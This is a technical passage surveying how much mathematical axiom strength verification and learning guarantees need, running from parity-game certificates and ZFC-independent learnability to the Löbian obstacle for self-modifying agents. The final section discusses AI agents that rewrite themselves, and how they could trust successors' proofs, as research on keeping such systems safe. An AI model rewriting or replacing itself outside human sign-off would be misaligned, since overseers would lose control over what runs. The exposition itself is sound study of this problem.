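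The definition of termination can matter too. One may define a relation as well-founded if it has no infinite descending sequence, or if induction along it is valid. According to Steila and Yokoyama, RCA₀ proves that the first property implies the second, but the converse is equivalent to ACA₀. Rocq and Lean use definitions based on induction, which also allow a constructive proof of Podelski and Rybalchenko's theorem.

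### A game whose answer is easy to check

Suppose an engineer asks a synthesis tool for a controller that answers every press. The tool might turn this request into a parity game with three positions:

- Idle, with rank 2: no press is waiting. The patient may press, which leads to Waiting, or do nothing.
- Waiting, with rank 1: the controller may deliver a dose, which leads to Served, or do nothing.
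- Served, with rank 0: the patient may press again, which leads to Waiting, or do nothing, which leads to Idle.

The controller wins if the smallest rank that occurs infinitely often is even. If the game stays at Waiting forever, that rank is 1 and the controller loses. It wins by delivering a dose whenever the game is at Waiting.

The tool can justify its answer by assigning the number 1 to Idle and Waiting and 0 to Served. A checker then tests each move that the strategy permits. The number must not rise on a move from a position of rank 2, and it must fall on a move from a position of rank 1. On a move from a position of rank 0, it may change in any way.

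| Move | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Idle to Idle | Must not rise | 1 ≥ 1 |
| Idle to Waiting | Must not rise | 1 ≥ 1 |
| Waiting to Served | Must fall | 1 > 0 |
| Served to Idle | None | |
| Served to Waiting | None | |

A short argument proves that the strategy wins. If the game reaches Served infinitely often, the smallest recurring rank is 0. Otherwise, after the last visit to Served, the number never rises, and it falls at each visit to Waiting. It can fall only finitely many times, so the game visits Waiting only finitely often and the smallest recurring rank is 2. The argument does not need determinacy or any theorem about infinite trees.

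If a fault stopped the controller from delivering doses, the patient would win by pressing once, and this strategy would certify that no suitable controller exists. In any finite parity game, one side has a positional winning strategy, and Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski note that even a very weak fragment of arithmetic proves this. Synthesis tools that work from specifications about single runs usually reduce these specifications to finite games, so the tools need results close to Büchi's theorem but not the full strength of Rabin's.

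The certificate also brings the claim back to Π1 form. With this strategy, every press leads to a dose on the controller's next move, and primitive recursive arithmetic can prove that by induction. In general, if every run of a finite system must eventually reach some event, it must do so within as many steps as there are states, because a longer delay would repeat a state and the system could then loop forever without reaching it.

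Other tools can supply similar evidence. A model checker that finds a violation can output a path to a loop and the loop. To support a safety claim, it can output an invariant, and a termination tool can output a ranking function. As with the multipliers for neural networks, the user can then trust a small checker instead of the complicated program that found the answer, but still has to trust or prove that the game or automaton represents the specification correctly.

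### Answers that need the strong theorem

Some answers have no certificate that a weak theory can use. Primitive recursive arithmetic, for example, can check that the Ackermann function's inputs decrease in the required order at each recursive call. It can also prove that the function terminates on any particular input, by carrying out the computation. But it cannot prove that the function terminates on every input, whatever certificate is supplied.

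Rabin's algorithm is a more extreme example. It answers yes to every sentence ψₓ about parity games on infinite trees. Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski cite a result that, for some particular n, ACA₀ and ψₙ together imply that Π¹₁-CA₀ is consistent. So if Π¹₁-CA₀ is consistent, as Π¹₂-CA₀ proves, it cannot prove ψₙ. The record of the algorithm's computation is finite and easy to check, but it only establishes that the algorithm answered yes. Concluding that ψₙ is true requires the strong theorem. No other certificate would help, because a certificate that Π¹₁-CA₀ could check and prove sufficient would give a proof of ψₙ in Π¹₁-CA₀.

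Sentences like this are about all labellings of an infinite tree and rarely come up in software verification. If the tool's answer is instead a Π1 safety claim, relying on the strong theorem is less risky than it looks, because the axioms behind it only have to be consistent for the claim to be true.

### Friedman's conjecture and some exceptions

Friedman (1999) conjectured in a mailing-list post, *grand conjectures*, that elementary function arithmetic (EFA), which is even weaker than primitive recursive arithmetic, can prove every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finite objects. EFA has the basic rules for addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and allows induction only for statements whose quantifiers have explicit limits. It cannot prove that a program computing towers of exponents always halts.

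In *Number theory and elementary arithmetic*, Avigad describes EFA as surprisingly robust, since it can prove many theorems of number theory and combinatorics. He also considers whether EFA can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, as Friedman's conjecture would imply. In a message announcing the paper, Avigad (2002) doubted that it makes much clear sense to ask how likely this is.

Verification uses some combinatorial theorems that EFA is too weak to prove. Kruskal's theorem states that any infinite sequence of finite trees contains one that embeds in a later one. It justifies standard methods for proving that systems of rewriting rules terminate. Friedman showed that ATR₀ cannot prove it, and found a Π2 version about finite lists of trees that ATR₀ cannot prove either. These results don't refute his conjecture, because Kruskal's theorem is about infinite sequences and Friedman devised the finite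 version to be hard to prove. Termination proofs for particular rewriting systems may also need far weaker axioms. Dieter Hofbauer showed in 1992 that if the multiset path ordering, one of these standard methods, proves that a finite system terminates, then a primitive recursive function bounds the number of steps.

Higman's lemma is a similar theorem about words. In any infinite sequence of words over a finite alphabet, one can obtain some word from a later one by deleting letters. The lemma has the same strength over RCA₀ as the theorem behind size-change termination, so EFA cannot prove it. A tool that depends on the lemma can still produce simple certificates.

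Suppose two programs communicate through a queue that may lose messages and can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states. A model checker starts from the forbidden situations and works backwards to find every queue content from which one of them is reachable. If a sequence of messages is dangerous in this sense, so is every longer sequence that contains it, because the extra messages might get lost. The tool therefore only has to list, for each state of the two programs, the dangerous sequences that contain no shorter dangerous one. Higman's lemma guarantees that this list eventually stops changing, although that may take longer than any primitive recursive bound. Once the list is complete, "the queue contains none of the listed sequences" is an invariant, which a checker can confirm without using Higman's lemma.

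## Learning guarantees that depend on set theory

Learning theory studies how often a network will be right about new images, which a robustness certificate does not establish. A typical guarantee is that, given enough random examples, a method will probably produce a rule with a small error, whatever process generates the examples.

Before looking for a good learning method, theorists ask whether any method could work. They define a learner as any function from finite lists of examples to rules. If the examples are real numbers, "there is a learner" is a claim about arbitrary functions on the real numbers. It isn't a Π1, Σ1 or Π2 sentence, or even a sentence of second-order arithmetic. The continuum hypothesis can change the truth of such a claim, though it makes no difference to the pump.

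### Estimating the maximum

*Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues) starts with a website that can show one of several advertisements, each of which appeals to a certain set of users. The task is to choose the advertisement whose audience will visit the site most often, using only a sample of past visitors.

The general problem is called estimating the maximum, or EMX. A learner sees a random sample from an unknown probability distribution over a domain X. It must then choose a set from a given family of subsets of X, with a probability close to the highest in the family. For any ε and δ above 0, there must be a sample size that lets the learner get within ε of that maximum with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

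*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) studies the family of all finite subsets of X and allows only distributions concentrated on countably many points. Finite sets can then have probability as close to 1 as one likes, so the learner has to output a finite set that captures nearly all the probability after seeing only a few points.

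This is easy for the natural numbers. Given two numbers, such as 3 and 17, a learner can keep the larger and output every number from 0 to 17. Given m numbers, it does the same with the largest. If one more number is drawn, it falls outside the output only if it is larger than all the others. Each of the m + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so this happens with probability at most 1/(m + 1). With eight numbers, the output misses at most 1/9 of the probability on average, so the chance that it misses 1/3 or more is at most 1/3.

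The method works because one kept number is enough to reconstruct a finite set that contains the whole sample. Ben-David and colleagues call this monotone compression. They prove that a learner for the finite subsets of X exists exactly when, for some fixed k, keeping k points is enough however large the sample is.

### How many points to keep

Keeping the largest number doesn't work on the interval [0, 1], because infinitely many numbers lie below the one kept. Whether a different ordering helps depends on how many real numbers there are. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the natural numbers, ℵ₁ for the next infinite size, then ℵ₂ and so on. The smallest size above all of these is ℵ_ω. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that [0, 1] has size ℵ₁.

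If the continuum hypothesis holds, keeping two points of a finite sample is enough to recover a finite set containing all of it. The axiom of choice then provides an ordering of [0, 1], unrelated to the usual one, in which every point has only countably many points before it. For each point x, fix a list of the points before it. Given a finite sample, keep its last point x in the ordering and the sample point y that comes latest in x's list. Anyone who receives these two points can tell which is x, because it comes later in the ordering. They then output x and its list up to and including y, which together form a finite set containing the whole sample.

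One point is not enough. Suppose it were, and let R(x) be the finite set reconstructed from x.

1. Choose a countably infinite set C of points. All the sets R(x) for x in C together contain only countably many points, so some point z is in none of them.
2. For each x in C, the sample {x, z} must be reconstructible from x or from z. It can't be from x, because z is not in R(x).
3. So R(z) contains every x in C. But C is infinite and R(z) is finite, which is a contradiction.

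Ben-David and colleagues extend both arguments one infinite size at a time.

| Size of X | Points to keep |
|---|---|
| Finite | 0 |
| ℵ₀ | 1 |
| ℵ₁ | 2 |
| ℵₖ | k + 1 |
| ℵ_ω or larger | No fixed number is enough |

A learner for the finite subsets of [0, 1] therefore exists exactly when the interval has fewer than ℵ_ω points. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove that this condition holds. In Gödel's constructible universe, the interval has ℵ₁ points, so a learner exists. Cohen's forcing can produce models of ZFC in which the interval has more than ℵ_ω points and no learner exists. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers to call this result "independent" because "undecidable" usually means that no program can answer every question in a family.

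### Bandits, missing labels and coin flips

Other researchers have extended the result to more familiar problems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option, sees its reward, and tries to find an option close to the best. Hanneke and Yang's *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* translates EMX into a bandit problem with one option for each real number, so ZFC can't settle whether that problem has a learner either. Their construction uses noiseless rewards. For noisy rewards, *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* describes exactly which problems are learnable. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2025) shows that learnability can also be independent of ZFC in classification with many labels, when the learner must output a rule from a given class.

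In November 2026, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra gave a case that does not rely on EMX, in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*. Their learner sees only positive examples, such as medical records that list confirmed cases of a disease but never certify that anyone is free of it. The domain consists of a set A of size ℵ_ω and a sequence of extra points b₁, b₂, b₃, …, called markers. Each rule in the class labels as positive either a single point or all of A together with one marker.

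Suppose the sample contains many different points of A and no marker. A single-point rule would miss most of the positives, so the learner should output A with some marker, but the sample doesn't determine which one. If the learner picks a wrong marker that is common among future inputs, the error is large. A randomized learner avoids this by picking at random from the first hundred markers, so it picks each one only 1% of the time. ZFC proves that this approach works.

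A deterministic learner can vary its choices only by using the sample. If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can match every point of A with a different real number, pick a fraction that splits the sample into two reasonably large parts, and choose a marker according to the fraction and the number of points below it. That number varies from sample to sample, so no marker comes up too often. If A is much larger, a generalisation of Ramsey's theorem by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado gives an infinite part of A on which the learner either always outputs a single-point rule or always picks the same marker, for samples of the given size with no repeated points. In both cases, the learner fails on some distribution.

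In some universes of sets, ℵ_ω is large enough for the second argument, and in others there are more than ℵ_ω real numbers. Whether a deterministic learner exists is therefore independent of ZFC. Having more real numbers helps here but prevents EMX learning. The result also depends on the learner not seeing the order of the examples, which it could use as a source of random bits. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra prove in ZFC which classes have a deterministic learner when the domain is smaller than ℵ_ω, which includes all countable domains.

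### A perfect fit with an error of 1

In ordinary classification, the learner receives both positive and negative examples. A class of rules is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner achieves a small error with high probability, using a number of examples that doesn't depend on the distribution or on which rule in the class is true. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. The central theorem of the field is that if the VC dimension is finite, every learner that always outputs a rule from the class that fits all the examples will succeed.

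A finite list of points and rules is enough to show that the VC dimension is at least d. Ben-David and colleagues use this to show that, when distributions are concentrated on countably many points, a fixed class can't be PAC learnable in one universe of sets and unlearnable in another that contains the same points and rules. They also prove that EMX learning can't be characterised by any dimension whose lower bounds can be shown with finite evidence of this kind.

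For more general distributions, the central theorem also needs a measurability condition, which textbooks often leave out. A set is measurable if it has a well-defined probability. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (Pestov, 2011) describes what can go wrong without the condition, using an example that Durst and Dudley constructed around 1980 and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth adapted in 1989.

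Under the continuum hypothesis, [0, 1] can be ordered, as before, so that every point has only countably many points before it. Consider the class that contains, for each point y, a rule that labels exactly the points before y as positive, plus one rule that labels every point as positive. This class has VC dimension 1. Any rule that labels a point as positive also labels every earlier point as positive, so for any two points, one of the four possible labellings never occurs.

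The learner outputs the smallest of these positive sets, other than the whole interval, that contains all the positive examples. This set always fits the sample. Suppose the true rule labels everything positive and the examples are uniformly random. The learner outputs a countable set, which has total length 0, so a new random point lies outside it with probability 1. The learner's error is therefore 1, even after a billion examples.

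The usual proof fails because it compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample and assumes that certain events have probabilities. One such event is that a random point x comes before another random point y in the ordering. For any fixed y, only countably many points come before it, so the probability should be 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many points come after it, so the probability should be 1. By symmetry, it should be 1/2. These values contradict each other, so the event has no well-defined probability.

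### What ZFC proves without extra axioms

For decades, the known examples of this failure needed an axiom beyond ZFC. In *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) construct one in ZFC alone. They use null sets, which have total length 0 but may be uncountable, instead of countable sets. Some collections of null sets have a union that is not null. They take such a collection with as few sets as possible and combine its sets one after another. At each stage they have added fewer sets than the minimum, so the union so far is still null. This produces a growing chain of null sets whose union Y is not null.

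Their learner outputs the first set in the chain that contains all the positive examples. If the true rule labels everything positive and all the examples lie in Y, the error is again 1. Under the distribution they choose, every measurable event that includes all such samples has probability 1, so no one can show that the failure is unlikely. Pestov's definition of a learner is stricter because it requires the error to be measurable. The construction doesn't guarantee this, so a version of the question may still be open.

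Another learner might still succeed on the same class. Pestov studied this possibility using Martin's axiom, which follows from the continuum hypothesis but is also compatible with its negation. The axiom implies that a union of null sets is null whenever there are fewer of them than real numbers. Pestov's learner arranges all the rules in a suitable order and outputs the first that fits the examples. In the example with countable sets, he puts the rule "everything is positive" first. If that is the true rule, the learner finds it immediately. Otherwise, uniformly random examples are almost certain to be all negative, and the learner outputs a countable set, with error 0.

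In general, the learner never goes past the true rule, so it chooses among fewer rules than there are real numbers. Under Martin's axiom, the usual proof works for these rules. Pestov concludes that, under the axiom, a class of measurable sets is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures* (2011) uses the axiom to prove that some classes are learnable when no single point has positive probability, even if their VC dimension is infinite.

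ZFC refutes the claim that every fitting learner succeeds whenever the VC dimension is finite, at least under the definition that Campos and colleagues use, so the answer does not depend on further axioms. The weaker claim that some learner succeeds may depend on them. It follows from Martin's axiom, but neither Pestov nor Campos and colleagues determine whether it follows from ZFC alone.

The measurability condition excludes very little that an engineer would use. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, considers classifiers with adjustable parameters, where the label is a Borel function of the parameters and the input together. Borel functions are those built from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits, and neural networks with the usual activation functions meet this condition. The usual proof must bound the probability that some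 choice of parameters does much worse on the imaginary sample than on the real one. Gupta shows in ZFC that this event always has a well-defined probability, even when it is too complicated to be a Borel set, and formalises the main results in Lean. The central theorem therefore holds for a network of fixed design and finite VC dimension without assuming the continuum hypothesis or Martin's axiom.

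### Arbitrary functions and programs

The EMX learner for [0, 1] depends on an ordering that the axiom of choice provides but nobody can describe. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, argues that a function built from such an ordering shouldn't count as a solution, and proves that no Borel function can be an EMX learner for [0, 1].

In the simplest case, a sample has two points and a compression method keeps one of them. A finite reconstruction is possible only if each kept point could have come from finitely many pairs. If the choice varies continuously with the pair, the method must always keep the smaller number or always keep the larger, because switching between them would be a jump. If it always keeps the larger, 0.7 could have come from {0.1, 0.7}, {0.2, 0.7} or infinitely many other pairs. Always keeping the smaller has the same problem. Hart extends the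 argument to samples of any size and to Borel functions, which are continuous on a large enough part of their domain for the same reasoning to work.

A Borel EMX learner would give a Borel compression method, and no such method exists, so there is no Borel EMX learner, whatever the size of the continuum. Hart suggests that Ben-David and colleagues should have called their paper "EMX-learning is impossible". *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence* (2020) shows that no learner exists even under the weaker requirement of Lebesgue measurability.

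Hart's argument seems right about practice. Any program that handles real numbers through approximations computes a Borel function, so no program can be an EMX learner for [0, 1], even if the continuum hypothesis is true. But the argument doesn't refute the independence theorem, which uses the standard definition of a learner. Because that definition allows any function, impossibility results are stronger, but a positive result may only prove the existence of a learner that nobody can run.

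Agarwal and co-authors changed the definition in 2020 by requiring a computable PAC learner to be a program that halts on every input and outputs rules that are also programs that always halt. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) extends this definition from two labels to many. The stricter definition excludes some classes that were learnable before. For example, *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) presents a class of finite VC dimension whose rules a program can recognise, but which no program can learn, even if it may output rules from outside the class.

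Working with programs also changes the logical form of the question. If a program lists the rules in a class and computes their labels on natural numbers, "this class is PAC learnable" means there is a number d such that the rules can't label any d + 1 points in every possible way. This is a Σ2 statement, and *On statistical learning of graphs* (2025) proves that a family of such problems based on graphs has no simpler form. A Σ2 statement is arithmetical, so the continuum hypothesis can't affect it.

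Incompleteness can still affect it, as it affects the pump that searches for a contradiction. Consider a class whose nth rule labels every number negative if the first n strings contain no ZFC proof of 0 = 1. Otherwise, the rule labels as positive exactly the numbers in the nth set on a fixed list of all finite sets of numbers. If ZFC is consistent, the class contains only one rule, and a learner needs no examples. If ZFC is inconsistent, the class contains nearly all finite sets, and its VC dimension is infinite. So ZFC can't prove this class learnable unless ZFC is inconsistent.

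*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no program can decide, for every class given by a program, whether that class is learnable. A designer can avoid this difficulty by choosing a class that someone has already proved learnable.

### Data with finitely many digits

None of the papers on independence reports a practical guarantee that changed with the axioms. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their EMX problem may never arise in an application. Hart points out that the advertising example doesn't need real numbers, because fractions would identify the visitors just as well. A learner can list all fractions in a sequence, find the sample point that comes latest, and output everything up to that point, as with the natural numbers. If the data are 32-bit numbers, the domain is finite and the learner can output all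 of it without seeing any examples. This satisfies the definition of EMX learning for finite sets, but the output doesn't help anyone choose an advertisement.

Finite precision also allows a much simpler guarantee for classifiers. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, so there are at most 2³²'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. Assume that at least one of them labels every input correctly, and that training finds one that fits all m examples. A network with an error above 5% fits m independent examples with probability at most 0.95ᵐ. The probability that any such network fits them all is therefore at most

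2³²'⁰⁰⁰ × 0.95ᵐ

With about 433,000 examples, this is below 1%. For a fixed finite set of inputs and a fixed training program that always finds a fitting network, the claim "for every distribution with rational probabilities, the chance of an error above 5% is at most 1%" is Π1, because a computer can in principle check any one distribution by going through all possible samples. The proof of the claim needs only elementary arithmetic.

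For a network with a billion weights, the same calculation gives a requirement of more than 400 billion examples, so it is of little use for large models. It also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. A network trained on scans from one hospital may make far more errors on scans from another with different equipment, whichever axioms of set theory are used.

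## Agents that must trust the proofs of their successors

In most of the cases so far, people chose a theory, used it to prove something about a program, and then ran the program without the theory. But a program that replaces itself whenever it can prove the replacement safe uses a theory while it runs. Any proof that such a program is safe must therefore cover what that theory can prove.

Suppose the painkiller pump can install new versions of its software, but only after checking a proof, in some theory T, of the Π1 claim that the new version never causes a violation. The old version times its doses with a countdown, while the new version plans doses around the patient's condition and takes an action only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.

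The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher, and it rewrites itself when the searcher proves that switching to new code now has higher expected utility than searching further. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this requirement a "proof-carrying gate". In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a difficulty, now known as the Löbian obstacle, for agents that rely on such proofs.

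### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The statement □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ", is called a reflection principle. Anyone who thinks T's axioms are true accepts it for every φ. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T itself can do so only in trivial cases:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

This holds for any theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise. It follows from Gödel's second theorem:

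1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let T′ be T with the added axiom ¬φ.
2. T′ proves ¬φ, so it also proves ¬□φ, which means "T does not prove φ".
3. If T′ were inconsistent, T would prove φ. So "T does not prove φ" implies that T′ is consistent. T′ can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is inconsistent.
5. Adding ¬φ to T therefore gives a contradiction, so T proves φ.

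Let Safe(a) mean that action a causes no violation. The old version of the pump can read the new version's code, so it can prove that the new version takes an action a only if □Safe(a). To conclude that the new version is safe, it must infer Safe(a) from □Safe(a) for every action the new version might take. One possible action, b, is to deliver two doses at once, and T proves that b is not safe. If T also proved □Safe(b) → Safe(b), it would prove that □Safe(b) is false. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including Safe(b), T would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

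The old version therefore can't accept the new one on these grounds, even though both use the same theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives an even simpler case, in which a machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved an action safe, the machine can't act on the report. It has to get the proof and check each line, even though it already knows what the result will be.

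Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Roughly, if T proves the general statement that, for every k, φ(k) holds whenever φ(k) has a proof in T of at most k symbols, then T proves φ(k) within k symbols for all large enough k. The paper applies the theorem to a program that cooperates in a game if it finds a short proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of the program cooperate, because finding the proof makes the claim true. This effect doesn't help the pump, because finding a proof that a dose is safe doesn't make it safe.

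### Three generations of weaker theories

The old version can accept a successor that uses a weaker theory. For Π1 claims, it is enough to prove that the successor's theory is consistent.

| Generation | Theory | Successor it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| First | PA₂ = PA₁ + "PA₁ is consistent" | One that uses PA₁ |
| Second | PA₁ = PA + "PA is consistent" | One that uses PA |
| Third | PA | Only one that uses a theory PA proves consistent |

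The third generation can't accept a fourth that uses PA. It could accept one that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, because PA proves every finite selection of its axioms consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions that the same is true of ZFC. But a fourth generation limited in this way would be able to prove less than the third, and the decline would continue.

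The successor's theory must have lower consistency strength than the parent's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the obstacle by saying that the successor's theorems must be a proper subset of the parent's. That isn't quite right, because ZFC proves the consistency of the theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, even though ZFC refutes that axiom. A successor using this theory would still produce reliable Π1 safety proofs.

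For a fixed number of updates, the decline hardly matters. An engineer could start with Lean's theory, which proves that ZFC with 100 inaccessible cardinals is consistent. The next version could use ZFC with 100 inaccessible cardinals, the one after it ZFC with 99, and so on for about a hundred updates before any version had only ZFC. Even ZFC is far stronger than the pump's invariants require. But the engineer has to choose the starting theory with the number of updates in mind, and no version can move to a stronger theory than its parent's.

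### Trust that lasts for κ updates

Parametric polymorphism is a proposal that lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. The resulting theory, T_κ, has an axiom of this form for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with the later versions it permits, behaves safely through t updates. Each version installs a successor v only if T_κ proves Safe(κ, v). The axiom then gives Safe(κ − 1, v). Those κ − 1 updates plus the one that installed v make κ, so the parent can also prove Safe(κ, ·) for itself. Its successor can repeat the argument with the same theory.

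The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, by induction. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If they are true when κ is n, then all theorems of T_κ are true for n, so the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1. The first version is therefore safe through n updates for every n. Any violation would happen after finitely many updates, so there is never a violation.

This last step takes place outside T_κ. If T_κ could prove κ > 0, it could also prove its own consistency by applying the axiom to 0 = 1. The pump can therefore prove that it is safe "through κ updates" but can't prove that it is safe through even one. People can take this last step if they accept the argument about all values of κ.

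Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a similar idea for HOL4 in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*. Their work builds on earlier efforts to verify higher-order logic within itself. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison verified a detailed model of HOL Light's core, leaving out its rules for definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules and a verified kernel in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*.

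Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish an "inner" copy of higher-order logic, whose proofs are objects of study, from the "outer" logic in which they reason. Their software derives a reflection principle as follows:

1. Every sentence that the inner logic proves is true in every model of the inner logic.
2. If a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, it provides such a model.
3. For a given sentence φ, the software proves that φ means the same in this model as it does in the outer logic.
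4. So if the inner logic proves φ, then φ holds in the outer logic.

The inner logic cannot assume the cardinal, so the principle works only once. If the inner proofs can assume n nested inaccessible cardinals, the outer logic needs n + 1. To allow repeated updates, Fallenstein and Kumar use the number of cardinals in the role of κ. A new version v needs a proof that, for every t, the existence of t such cardinals implies Safe(t, v). The reflection principle then shows that, for every t, the existence of t + 1 cardinals implies Safe(t, v). The extra cardinal is not a problem, because checking the parent's safety through t + 1 updates only requires the successor to be safe through t updates.

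Someone still has to assume at the start that, for every t, t nested inaccessible cardinals exist. Lean's theory proves this for each particular t but not for all t at once, since the general statement would imply that Lean's theory is consistent. Mizar's set theory would be enough. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain the assumption from a Mahlo cardinal, which is much larger than necessary.

These cardinals are needed to trust proofs through models of higher-order logic. The pump's safety doesn't require them, since the argument for T_κ needs only that PA's axioms are true. Fallenstein and Kumar left applying their software to an actual self-modifying system for future work.

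### Assertible but perhaps not true

Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions "clever" but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". He suspects any solution to the problem as they posed it will too. His alternative adds a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect justification for it. The logic lets one infer that φ is assertible from φ, but it has no rule for inferring φ from the fact that φ is assertible. It also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences that use the predicate.

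A system with these rules can prove that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets a machine take an action if it has proved either that the action is safe or that "the action is safe" is assertible. This justifies the machine in acting on an assistant's report that a proof exists, without checking the proof line by line.

The sentence L, defined as "L is not assertible", does not produce a paradox. If L holds, then by the first rule L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false, which means that L is assertible. But we cannot infer L from "L is assertible", so no contradiction follows.

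Weaver's rule requires a stronger assumption about the axioms. Weaver proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency isn't enough, because if the original theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and then that everything is. The pump would then have permission to deliver two doses at once. A direct proof of a Π1 claim is reliable even in that theory, so using Weaver's rule loses the main advantage of such claims.

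The rule is also designed to let an agent act on another program's proofs. Letting a successor act independently is harder. For that, Weaver uses a sequence of unspecified numbers, each greater than the next, and concedes that this is also nonstandard. He also suggests letting the successor only think, while the original machine controls all actions.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, blocks Löb's theorem itself. The direct proof of the theorem needs a self-referential sentence and three rules about belief:

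- The agent believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ, it believes ψ.
- If it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.

Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply all three, and Ahrenbach shows that they become inconsistent once an agent can also form the self-referential sentence. His own logics drop the third rule. Dropping it is reasonable for a person, who may be unsure what she believes, but impossible when "believes" means "proves in T" and T contains PA. A proof is a finite object that a computer can check, so whenever T proves φ, T can also prove that it does. The pump's theory therefore satisfies the third rule.

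### Replacing proofs with probabilities

An agent might also accept a successor that is very probably reliable. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that probabilities can satisfy a reflection principle that truth cannot. There is a way to assign probabilities to all sentences, including sentences about the assignment itself, such that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

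A sentence L can be defined as "P(L) < 1". If P(L) were below 1, the assignment would give probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself, so P(L) would be 1. P(L) must therefore be 1, which makes L false. The assignment can give probability 1 to this false sentence without contradiction because it represents its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The method assumes an agent that knows all logical consequences of its axioms, and no program can know them all.

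*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses the same gap between probability 1 and truth to suggest that a theory could consistently include the principle "whatever this theory proves has probability 1". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises a similar hope for programs that estimate quantities by weighing heuristic arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent such a program from trusting itself, but the idea is hard to test until someone specifies how the program would work.

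Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and co-authors introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Over time, it assigns probabilities approaching 1 to the claim that its axioms yield no contradiction within any computable limit on proof length, although it can't prove that they are consistent. This guarantee applies only in the long run, and the early probabilities can be almost anything.

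In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to rewrite itself. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the response to each observation that it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that changes one of its own later responses. The agent needs to know how it will choose those responses, but not what they will be.

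The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the environment may not reward an agent merely for modifying itself. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up, relaxes this last assumption. It shows that an error of ε in the estimate can make self-modification look better by at most ε, and gives conditions under which such errors average out to zero over time. An average guarantee may be enough for an investor, but not for a pump that must never take a forbidden action. If the agent made a bad choice at decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make only 1,000 in the first million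 decisions, and the share would keep shrinking, but the bad choices would never stop. The theorems also show only that the agent would keep its current way of deciding, so an unsafe agent could satisfy them too.

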